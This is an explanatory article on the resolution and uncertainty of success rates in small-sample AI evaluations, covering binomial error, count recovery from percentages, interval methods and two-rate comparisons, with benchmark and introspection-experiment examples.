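# Resolution and uncertainty of rates in small-sample AI evaluations

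## What does a rate in an AI evaluation measure?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system an input, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of broken software, and applies a scoring rule to the output. When the rule allows only success or failure, the result is usually a percentage. Many of these percentages come from fewer than a hundred attempts, and some from ten or fifteen. Each is an estimate of a probability that nobody can observe directly, and with so few attempts the estimate can be far from the true value.

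### Items, trials and rates

An *item* is one question, task or concept on which an evaluator tests a system. A *trial* is one attempt at an item, which counts as a success or a failure. A *run* is one pass through all the items, so three runs over 40 items make 120 trials. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "task" where other writers use "question" or "problem".

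Items and trials need separate names because a language model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic gives the example of an agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools, which succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another.

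The *measured rate* is the number of successes, k, divided by the number of trials, n. Twelve successes in 40 trials give 30%. The *true rate* is the success probability that k/n estimates. It stays the same as long as the system and the test do, while the measured rate varies a little between repeats of the evaluation.

Evaluators often don't specify what they mean by "true rate." It can mean the system's average success probability on exactly these 40 items, or on the much larger population of similar items from which these 40 came. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer who wants to know whether an update broke anything on a fixed test suite. Someone choosing a model to review next month's contracts needs generalized accuracy, which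 is harder to estimate because the result also depends on which items happened to be chosen. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### The binomial model

The standard description of such data is much older than language models. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, sets it out for devices such as radiation detectors, where a trial is one exposure to a source and a success is an alarm. Suppose that the n trials are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution:

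P(k successes) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The mean and spread of the measured rate take only a few steps. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. One trial then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add up, so the count k has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its mean by n and its variance by n², which leaves

mean of k/n = p

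standard deviation of k/n = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The measured rate is thus right on average, and the standard deviation gives its typical distance from p in a single evaluation. For a system with a true rate of 30% and ten trials, the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 14.5 percentage points. The most likely count is three successes, but only about 27% of such evaluations would produce it. About 5% would produce six or more, and about 3% would produce none. With a hundred trials, the standard deviation falls to 4.6 points. Ten times as many trials make the estimate about three times as precise, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

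In practice p is unknown, so evaluators use the measured rate in its place. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, call the result the standard error, as most statisticians do.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Independence fails when items come in clusters. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions on each passage. If a passage is easy for a model, the model tends to get all of the questions on it right. Suppose a test has ten passages with four questions each, and a model always gets either all four right or all four wrong. The 40 trials then carry no more information than ten, and the formula with n = 40 gives half the true spread.

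Items obviously differ in difficulty, but treating them as if they shared one success probability is a less serious mistake than ignoring clusters, which produces false confidence. If the evaluator draws items at random from a large population and tries each one once, every trial has the same chance of success before the draw, namely the population average. The binomial model then holds, with that average as p. If the items are fixed, the binomial formula overstates the spread. Take 20 items, half with a success probability of 90% and half with 50%. The average is 70%, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points, while adding up the variances item by item gives 9.2. An evaluator who ignores the differences in difficulty is therefore slightly too cautious in this example.

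### Why the samples are small

More trials make a rate more precise, but the items they require are often expensive to produce. FrontierMath is a set of original research-level mathematics problems written by experts. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the top level has consisted of 43 problems since an update in June 2026. Two of these are public, and the standard scores use only the 41 private ones. In law, Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 labelled contracts that law students and experienced attorneys produced at an estimated cost of about $2 million.

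Trials of AI agents are expensive because one task can take dozens of steps, each of which calls the model at least once. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, at several hundred dollars, and a pass over its multimodal counterpart at more than $2,200 for the costliest model in the comparison. A team tuning an agent pays again after every change to the prompt or the software around the model. Some evaluators therefore use only part of the available data. *General AgentBench*, the benchmark in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), samples each dataset it draws on because running the full sets would cost too much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a testing exercise on data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks that had 156 tasks for each combination of model and language.

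A competition has a fixed number of problems, whatever the evaluator's budget. The AIME, an American mathematics contest often used to test reasoning, has 15 problems per paper.

Samples can also be small when the total is large, because evaluators often break results down by subject or type of task. Bowyer and colleagues point out that an earlier version of FrontierMath spread around 300 problems over 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. For a claim about one category, n is the number of trials in that category.

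Anthropic advises teams that are starting out to begin with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small sample can reveal. This advice is reasonable for a change that lifts a success rate from 20% to 80%, but it doesn't justify reading meaning into a difference of a few points. Anthropic also says that more mature agents may need larger tests.

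### Layers, steering vectors and probes

Some evaluations examine a model's internals as well as its answers. A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of processing stages called *layers*, each of which changes the numbers. Google's Gemma3-27B, whose internals anyone can inspect, has 62 layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's internal state, or activations, at that layer.

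A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that represents a concept and that researchers can add to a model's internal state. One way to obtain a vector for cats is to record the model's activations for prompts that ask it to talk about cats and for prompts that ask it to talk about anything, then extract the main direction in which the two sets differ. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when such a vector was added while a model was writing, the model began to talk about cats unprompted. In the notation of *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the state H at the chosen layer becomes H + αv, where v is the vector and α is the strength of the injection. The remaining layers then process the altered state, so an earlier injection passes through more layers.

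A *probe* is a classifier, usually a simple one, trained to predict something from a model's internal states without changing them. A researcher might record the activations at layer 20 for several hundred true and false statements, train a classifier to separate the two groups, and count how often it classifies new statements correctly.

Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best for a probe or an injection, so they run the same test over many layers, and often over several strengths or prompts too. This is called a *sweep*, and each combination of settings is a *configuration*. Testing all 62 layers of Gemma3-27B at four strengths would make 248 configurations, each with its own measured rate and sampling error.

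### False positives and AUROC

A detection rate means little without a rate of false alarms. In a *control trial* the thing to be detected is absent, and the *false positive rate* is the share of control trials in which a detection is still reported. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment that injected steering vectors into a version of Gemma3-27B that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. At strengths up to 4, the model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of the trials that contained one. It made the same claim in 42.3% of the control trials, so its answers carried no information about whether an injection had taken place.

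Many detectors, including probes, give a score instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which the score counts as a detection. A lower cutoff catches more real cases but also produces more false positives. The AUROC summarises performance over all possible cutoffs. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

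Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negative cases score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in ten of the twelve possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Because the twelve pairs come from only seven cases, the AUROC is about as uncertain as you would expect from a sample of seven.

### The concept-injection experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) combines nearly all of these elements in one experiment, which tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. A model can talk fluently about its inner workings without any access to them, because its training data include a great deal of human introspection. Lindsey therefore put something known into the model's internal state, so that the model's report could be checked against it.

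He began with 50 randomly selected words, including "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread". For each word, he prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, leaving a vector for what was particular to that word.

Lindsey's prompt told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that half of the trials would contain one while the rest were controls. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To inject a thought, Lindsey added the vector for one word at a chosen layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the reply.

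A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, served as judge. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, said yes, and then named the right concept or something close to it. A model that says "bread" before reporting a thought about bread may have just read its own output, so the judge was instructed to fail such replies. Lindsey also ran control trials without an injection. To check whether the injections merely made the model more likely to say yes, he injected the same vectors while it answered unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

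The sweep tested four injection strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) at layers spaced roughly evenly through each model. Every combination of model, layer and strength got 50 trials, with words drawn at random from the list. The words are the items, a layer together with a strength is a configuration, and each model's rate in a configuration is a count out of 50. That rate estimates the chance that the model will give a reply that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, passes, so any systematic error by the judge biases the rate, however many trials there are.

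The words almost certainly differ in difficulty. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a similar experiment on Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts, split into two groups by how often the model detected them. The average detection rate was 66.1% in the upper group and 8.8% in the lower. Part of that gap arises because the concepts were grouped by detection rate, but not all of it is due to chance. A classifier given only the concept vectors could assign them to the right group with 75.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups), compared with 50% for guessing. So for Lindsey's rates, p is best read as an average over words. A rate of 20% could come from a model that detects every word one time in five, or from one that always detects a fifth of the words and never detects the rest.

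## How small a difference can a measured rate show?

If a system succeeds in k of n trials, its measured rate is k/n. Because k is a whole number, the smallest possible change in the rate is 1/n. This is the *step*, which some writers call the resolution or granularity. With ten trials, the rate can take eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In general, n trials allow n + 1 values. A system with a true rate of 25% can't score 25% on ten trials. The closest possible scores are 20% and 30%.

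The last column of the table counts the whole percentages between 0% and 100% that can't occur at each n, even after rounding.

| Trials (n) | Step, in percentage points | Lowest rates above zero | Impossible whole percentages, out of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 90 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 6.7%, 13.3%, 20% | 85 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 3.3%, 6.7%, 10% | 70 |
| 43 | 2.3 | 2.3%, 4.7%, 7.0% | 57 |
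| 50 | 2 | 2%, 4%, 6% | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1%, 2%, 3% | 0 |

Some of the impossible values are round numbers that people use as targets. An odd number of trials can't give 50%, so on 15 trials the closest results are 46.7% and 53.3%. A rate of 25% requires a multiple of four trials, so 100 is the only n in the table that can give it. Lindsey's concept-injection experiment ran 50 trials in each configuration, so the rate for a single configuration can't be an odd percentage.

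Reporting more decimals doesn't improve a rate's resolution. Eight successes in 30 trials can be reported as 26.7% or 26.667%, but the nearest other possible rates are still 23.3% and 30%. For any n up to 100, a reader who knows n can work out the number of successes from the rate rounded to a whole percentage. Decimals then help only a reader who doesn't know n, by narrowing down the fractions that could have produced the rate.

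### Recovering the counts

Because so few values are possible, a reader can often work out the number of successes from the percentage. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. One solved conjecture would be 1.5% and three would be 4.4%, so the model solved two.

The same calculation can expose mistakes. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test* (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means), used it to check averages in psychology papers, where people often answer questions on a whole-number scale. For example, if a paper reports a mean of 6.28 from 52 people, their answers should add up to about 6.28 × 52 = 326.56. The nearest whole number is 327, but 327 / 52 rounds to 6.29, so no set of whole-number answers from 52 people can have the reported mean.

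A success rate is a mean of zeros and ones, so the test works for percentages too. Brown and Heathers mention a report that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with a statement. This is impossible, because 246 people are 29.0% of 847 and 247 are 29.2%.

Such errors were common. Of 260 psychology articles, 71 contained means that Brown and Heathers could test, and 36 of those 71 had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each. The scrutiny package for the statistical language R can now run the test, and its guide *GRIMMER* describes an extension to standard deviations.

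An impossible percentage proves there is an error, which may be a typo in the rate or a trial the evaluator dropped without changing the stated n. Exact halves can be rounded up or down, and Brown and Heathers accept both results. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or exactly 12.5%. The published figure is 13%, but R's standard rounding function would give 12% because it rounds halves to the nearest even number.

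When a paper doesn't report n, readers can sometimes work it out from several rates on the same test. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's prompt over several rounds and checks the result on a set of validation problems. Two models scored 62.5%, 78.1%, 15.6% and 12.5% on these problems with different prompts. If both models faced the same set and tried each problem once, 32 is the only set size below 64 that fits all four scores, with 20, 25, 5 and 4 problems solved.

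The method rejected a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini when the score fell from 15.6% to 12.5%, a loss of one problem out of 32. The same model then took a 30-problem test twice with an identical prompt, and solved four problems the first time and three the second. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference as large as the one that led the method to reject the new prompt.

Recovering a count also requires a rate that is one count divided by another. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a "partial score" of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If a task can earn a fraction of a point, there is no whole number of successes to recover. When an evaluator averages several runs, the denominator is the number of items times the number of runs. Brown and Heathers make the same adjustment for questionnaires that average several questions per person.

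### The FrontierMath scores

On FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The set has 43 problems, but 42 out of 43 is 97.67%, which rounds to 97.7%. Failing exactly one problem would give 97.6% only if the set had 41 or 42 problems.

The denominator is probably 41, because Epoch AI's standard scores leave out the two public problems. Each problem earns one point or none, and 40 out of 41 is 97.56%. OpenAI's table gives no counts, but we can test this explanation against its scores for other models. The table below shows the closest possible rate for each reported score.

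| Reported score | Models | With 41 problems | With 42 problems | With 43 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | 40/41 = 97.6% | 41/42 = 97.6% | 42/43 = 97.7% |
| 87.8% | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 36/41 = 87.8% | 37/42 = 88.1% | 38/43 = 88.4% |
| 83.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34/41 = 82.9% | 35/42 = 83.3% | 36/43 = 83.7% |
| 73.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 30/41 = 73.2% | 31/42 = 73.8% | 31/43 = 72.1% |

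Three of the four scores match a whole number of solved problems out of 41, and two of those match no whole number out of 42 or 43. GPT-6 Astra therefore most likely solved 40 of the 41 private problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 83.0% fits none of the three sizes. Someone may have rounded 82.9% to 83% and later written it as 83.0%. The score could also be an average over several runs, but with 41 problems that would take at least 20 runs.

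In its text, OpenAI rounds Astra's score to 98%. With one failure, 98% would fit any set of 40 to 66 problems, so a decimal is useful here.

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, whereas OpenAI gives it 87.8%. These scores correspond to 37 and 36 of 41 problems, a difference of one. The article also reports that AI systems have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. This is consistent with Astra's score of 97.6%, because the claim combines attempts by different models at different times. Single-run and cumulative totals also differed in earlier results. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) in one run, which brought the number ever solved by any model to 17 (35%).

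The denominator can also change between versions of a benchmark. Tier 4 scores were based on 48 problems before the June 2026 update, so each problem was worth 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 now. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that faults in two problems, one of them in the automatic grader, had affected earlier scores. It also suggests that Epoch AI's results on the main FrontierMath set may differ from OpenAI's partly because one evaluation used 180 problems and the other 290. Recovering a count from a score therefore requires knowing which version and subset the evaluator used.

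### Differences between groups

Subtracting one rate from another can produce a finer scale than either rate has. If one system succeeds in k of 10 trials and another in j of 15, the difference is

k/10 − j/15 = (3k − 2j)/30

The numerator can be almost any whole number from −30 to 30, so the difference moves in steps of 1/30, or 3.3 points. The rates themselves move in steps of 10 and 6.7 points. For any two group sizes, the step of the difference is 1 divided by the least common multiple of the sizes.

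The finer steps add no information, because they come only from the groups having different sizes. One more success still changes the difference by 10 points in the group of 10 and by 6.7 points in the group of 15. The different sizes also make exact ties rare, since only six of the 176 possible pairs of counts give equal rates, such as 4/10 and 6/15. Two systems that both succeed half the time would tie in about 6% of such comparisons, compared with 18% if each had ten trials. An evaluator should therefore expect a small difference even when the systems are equally good.

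OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to 28 of its 48 older Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second, which is 7 and 11 problems. With groups of 28 and 20, the difference between the two rates is always a multiple of 1/140, or about 0.7 percentage points, but one more solution among the 28 would have reduced the 30-point difference by 3.6 points. Epoch AI did not find even the 30-point difference statistically significant.

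### AUROC and false positive rates

The AUROC also moves in fixed steps because it is a share of positive-negative pairs. With P positive and N negative cases, each step is 1/(P × N), or half that when there are ties. With three positive and four negative cases, an AUROC of 0.90 is impossible, because the nearest values are 10.5/12 (0.875) and 11/12 (0.917).

With ten positive and ten negative cases, the AUROC changes in steps of 0.01. Each case belongs to ten of the 100 positive-negative pairs, so if one positive case falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC drops by 0.10. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two probes on a sample of this size could easily come from a single example.

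False positive rates cause more trouble, because evaluators often want them to be very low. On 30 control trials, the measured rate can be 0%, 3.3%, 6.7% and so on, but not 1%. A researcher who claims to have set a detector to a 1% false positive rate on 30 controls has found a cutoff that produced no false positives. A cutoff whose actual false positive rate is 5% would also produce none in 21% of such tests.

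In *The Price of Thinking*, a study of what calls to language models cost, Moon (2026) avoids a similar problem with the 99th percentile, the cost that only 1% of calls exceed. Before collecting the main data, Moon decided to report this percentile only for tests with at least 100 items, so left it out for a test with 30 mathematics problems. Setting a detector's cutoff at a 1% false positive rate means estimating the 99th percentile of its scores on control trials, so a minimum of 100 control trials would be sensible too.

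### The smallest possible p-value

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if there is no real difference. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A small experiment can have too few samples for p to fall below 0.05, whatever the result.

Suppose a researcher compares two prompts on the same five tasks and notes which prompt does better on each. The *sign test* treats each task as a fair coin toss, as it would be if the prompts were equally good. The most extreme outcome is a sweep, where one prompt wins all five tasks. Counting a sweep by either prompt, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. The next possible p-value, for four wins and one loss, is 0.375. Five wins out of five therefore miss the 0.05 level, while six out of six give a p-value of 0.031.

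The sign test ignores ties, which are frequent when each task has only two possible scores. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, a rewritten prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on 30 AIME problems from 8 correct (26.7%) to 10 (33.3%). The model gained two problems and lost none, so the other 28 were ties and only two pairs remain for the test. The p-value is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, the probability that two coin tosses land the same way, so this gain of nearly seven points is very weak evidence that the new prompt is better.

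A *permutation test* works with many kinds of data. A computer repeatedly shuffles the group labels on the results and counts how often the difference between groups is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in b of B shuffles, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The added ones count the real labelling, which is also one of the possible labellings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact when the shuffled labellings are distinct from one another and from the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 with 99 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

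Many programs instead return b/B, which can be exactly zero. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), using b/B often raises the risk of declaring a difference where there is none, and most published p-values from permutation tests are too low by about 1/B.

Running more shuffles in a permutation test can't make up for having too few trials. There are only 20 ways to divide six trials into two groups of three, so if the test counts differences in both directions, its p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1.

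### A fine step and a precise estimate

The step between possible rates shrinks as 1/n, while the standard deviation of a measured rate shrinks only as 1/√n, so the typical error covers more steps as the number of trials grows. For a system with a true rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 15.8 points on ten trials, or 1.6 steps. On 100 trials it is 5 points, or five steps, and on 1,000 trials it is 1.6 points, or 16 steps. A one-step difference is weak evidence at any sample size, and it gets weaker as the sample grows.

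Repeated runs can make the step between possible scores much finer without adding items. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports AIME accuracy by year, based on 16 responses to each question. One version of the analysis excludes questions that models may have seen in training, which leaves only two of the 30 questions from 2022. Their 32 responses give a step of 3.1 points, slightly finer than the 3.3 points that one response to each of the 30 questions would give. But a model that always solves one of the two questions and never the other will score 50%, however it would have done on the 28 excluded questions.

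Moon's results show that measuring a rate in much finer steps can make it only a little more certain. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 30 AIME problems once each and got 28 right, with a 95% interval (the range of true rates compatible with the data) from 77.9% to 99.2%. Claude Sonnet 5, at its default settings, answered the same problems five times each and got 137 of 150 right, with an interval from 81.3% to 98.7%. Sonnet's rate can change in steps of 1/150 instead of 1/30, but its interval is only about a fifth narrower because Moon calculated it from 30 problems, not 150 independent answers.

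## How uncertain is a rate from ten, thirty or a hundred trials?

A system that succeeds in three of ten trials has a measured rate of 30%, but its true rate could easily be 15% or 50%. The chance of exactly three successes in ten is 27% if the true rate is 30%, 13% if it is 15%, and 12% if it is 50%. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result.

The 95% describes the method rather than any single result. Suppose an evaluator repeated a ten-trial evaluation many times and calculated an interval each time. With a good method, about 95% of those intervals would include the true rate. This share is the method's *coverage*. The most common method's coverage is well below 95% on small samples.

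### Four ways to calculate an interval

The *Wald interval*, also called the normal approximation, is the one in most introductory textbooks. It takes the measured rate and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean:

k/n ± 1.96 × √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n)

For three successes in ten trials, this is 30% ± 28.4 points, or 1.6% to 58.4%.

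The Wald formula uses the measured rate to calculate the spread, although the spread really depends on the true rate. The *Wilson interval* corrects this. It contains every true rate p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, with the standard deviation calculated from p itself:

|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits. With z = 1.96, they are

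[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For three successes in ten trials, the interval is (4.92 ± 3.43)/13.84, or 10.8% to 60.3%. Its midpoint is 35.6% rather than 30% because the formula in effect adds about four trials, half of them successes, which moves the estimate towards 50%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal distribution. For k observed successes, its lower limit is the true rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the true rate at which k or fewer would. For three successes in ten trials, the interval is 6.7% to 65.2%, because a system with a true rate of 6.7% has a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and a system with a true rate of 65.2% has a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. The interval's coverage is at least 95% for every true rate, but it is wider than the Wilson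 interval, by nine percentage points in this example.

The fourth method is Bayesian and starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs about the true rate before the test. A uniform prior makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. With this prior, after k successes in n trials, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) is the beta distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For three successes in ten trials, the posterior is Beta(4, 8) and the interval is 10.9% to 61.0%. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, an interpretation that people often wrongly apply to the other three methods.

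The table applies the four methods to a rate of 30% at three sample sizes, and to ten failures out of ten.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.6–58.4% | 13.6–46.4% | 21.0–39.0% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 10.8–60.3% | 16.7–47.9% | 21.9–39.6% | 0–27.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.7–65.2% | 14.7–49.4% | 21.2–40.0% | 0–30.8% |
| Beta posterior | 10.9–61.0% | 16.7–48.0% | 21.9–39.6% | 0.2–28.5% |

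With a hundred trials, the methods agree to within about a point, but the interval is still 18 points wide. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) calculated that, for a true rate of 80%, an interval of ten points either way requires 61 trials, five points requires 245, and two and a half points requires 983.

### Why the Wald interval fails

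When a system fails every trial, k/n is zero, so the standard error in the Wald formula is also zero. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the system can never succeed. The same happens at 100% when it succeeds every time. Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for language models on a 20-question test of tool use and on the 15 problems of a 2025 AIME paper, and found Wald intervals of zero width on both. They also found intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%. With ten trials, this happens when the system succeeds one, two, eight or nine times.

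The coverage of the Wald interval also rises and falls erratically as the number of trials grows. For a system with a true rate of 50%, three successes in 11 trials give an interval from 1.0% to 53.6%, which includes the true rate. The intervals for four to eight successes also include it, so the coverage is the chance of getting three to eight successes, which is 93.5%. With 12 trials, three successes give an interval from 0.5% to 49.5%, which excludes the true rate. Only four to eight successes now give an interval that includes it, so the extra trial lowers the coverage to 85.4%.

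This happens because the number of successes is a whole number. Each possible count produces an interval that either includes the true rate or doesn't, so when a count switches between the two, coverage gains or loses that count's whole probability at once. No method based on counts can avoid such jumps entirely. In the same example, the Wilson interval's coverage moves from 93.5% to 96.1% but stays close to 95%, while the Wald interval's coverage is mostly below 95%.

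The problem is worse near 0% and 100%. In Anglin's simulations with true rates of 80% to 95% and fewer than 50 trials, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90%, and sometimes 60% or lower. Many AI evaluations have rates near these extremes, because developers tend to be interested in tasks that models almost always get right or harmful behaviour that models rarely show.

### What the simulations found

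Researchers can measure coverage by simulating evaluations in which they know the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each, they generated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), calculated intervals by several methods, and counted how many included the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals included the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% at every size. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

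The *bootstrap* draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. In the same tests, it did about as badly as Wald. If all ten trials fail, every new sample also contains ten failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as Wald's does.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulated pass rates ranged from 2% to 98%, with more near the ends than in Bowyer and colleagues' test. The table shows the coverage of four methods with a stated level of 95%.

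| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Bayesian | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% |

These are averages over many true rates, and coverage was much lower in some cases. In the worst combination of true rate and sample size, the Wald interval's coverage was 16.6%, compared with 81.0% for the Bayesian interval and 90.8% for Wilson. For example, with a true rate of 2% and ten trials, 82% of evaluations produce no successes, and the Wald interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The Bayesian interval misses the true rate in the other 18%, because even one success gives it a lower limit of 2.3%. Wilson's lower limit with one success is 1.8%, so it still includes the true rate.

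The three papers agree that evaluators with small samples should avoid the Wald interval and the ordinary bootstrap, but they recommend different replacements. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Arawjo recommends Wilson, partly for consistency with the other methods in evalstats. Anglin prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. For three successes out of ten, that gives 10.6% to 60.8%, almost the same as Wilson, so the choice between these two makes little difference. For the Bayesian interval, a uniform prior may fit poorly when the true rate is likely to be near 0% or 100%, but Bowyer and colleagues found that a mismatch between the prior and the real distribution of rates mattered less as the data grew.

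There is a bigger disagreement about very small samples. Evalstats prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, whereas Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for samples as small as three. Arawjo says the limit is only loosely based on the simulations, where it became hardest to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences at around 15 items. Other research had also found that a method for correcting AI judges' scores works poorly with very few human labels.

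Neither reason applies to the interval for a single rate, and Arawjo's own appendix recommends the Wilson interval from ten items upwards. With ten trials and a true rate of 50%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 97.9% of the time. An evaluator who has only ten trials should still report it. A reader who sees only "30%" is more likely to overrate the result than one who also sees that the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

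### Comparing two rates

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network called a network range. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, and another version did so in 6 of 10. With only 10 runs per version, the doubled success rate is weak evidence that the second version is better.

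*Fisher's exact test* measures how weak it is. Together, the two versions had nine successes in 20 runs. If they were equally good, those nine successes would be spread at random over the 20 runs. The probability that exactly six of them would fall among the second version's ten runs is

C(10, 6) × C(10, 3) / C(20, 9) = 25,200 / 167,960 = 15.0%

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding the probabilities of seven, eight and nine gives 18.5%. A gap of the same size in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the p-value is twice this, or 0.37. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons.

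The second version would have needed at least nine successes in ten runs to differ from the first version's 3 of 10 at the conventional 5% significance level. Eight successes give a p-value of 0.07, and nine give 0.02. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, a comparison with ten runs of each version would reach the 5% level only about 12% of the time. This probability is the *power* of the comparison. Raising it to 80% would take roughly 50 runs of each version.

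A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors for both versions sounds more favourable, giving a 90% probability that the second has the higher true rate. Bowyer and colleagues prefer this kind of analysis to Fisher's test, which they found too cautious on small samples. They cite a proof that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with an extreme prior, under which one model is assumed at the start to always succeed and the other to always fail. But the 90% also depends on a prior. Uniform priors treat the two versions as unrelated, which makes large differences between them quite plausible before any trials are run. Two versions of the same model are probably more alike than that, and a prior that reflected this would bring the 90% closer to 50%.

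An interval for the difference is more informative than either number. Newcombe's hybrid score method, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates, gives a range from 12 points in favour of the first version to 60 points in favour of the second. The runs are therefore compatible with a small decline, no change, or a large improvement. They also cover only one network, so they can't show how either version would do on a different one.

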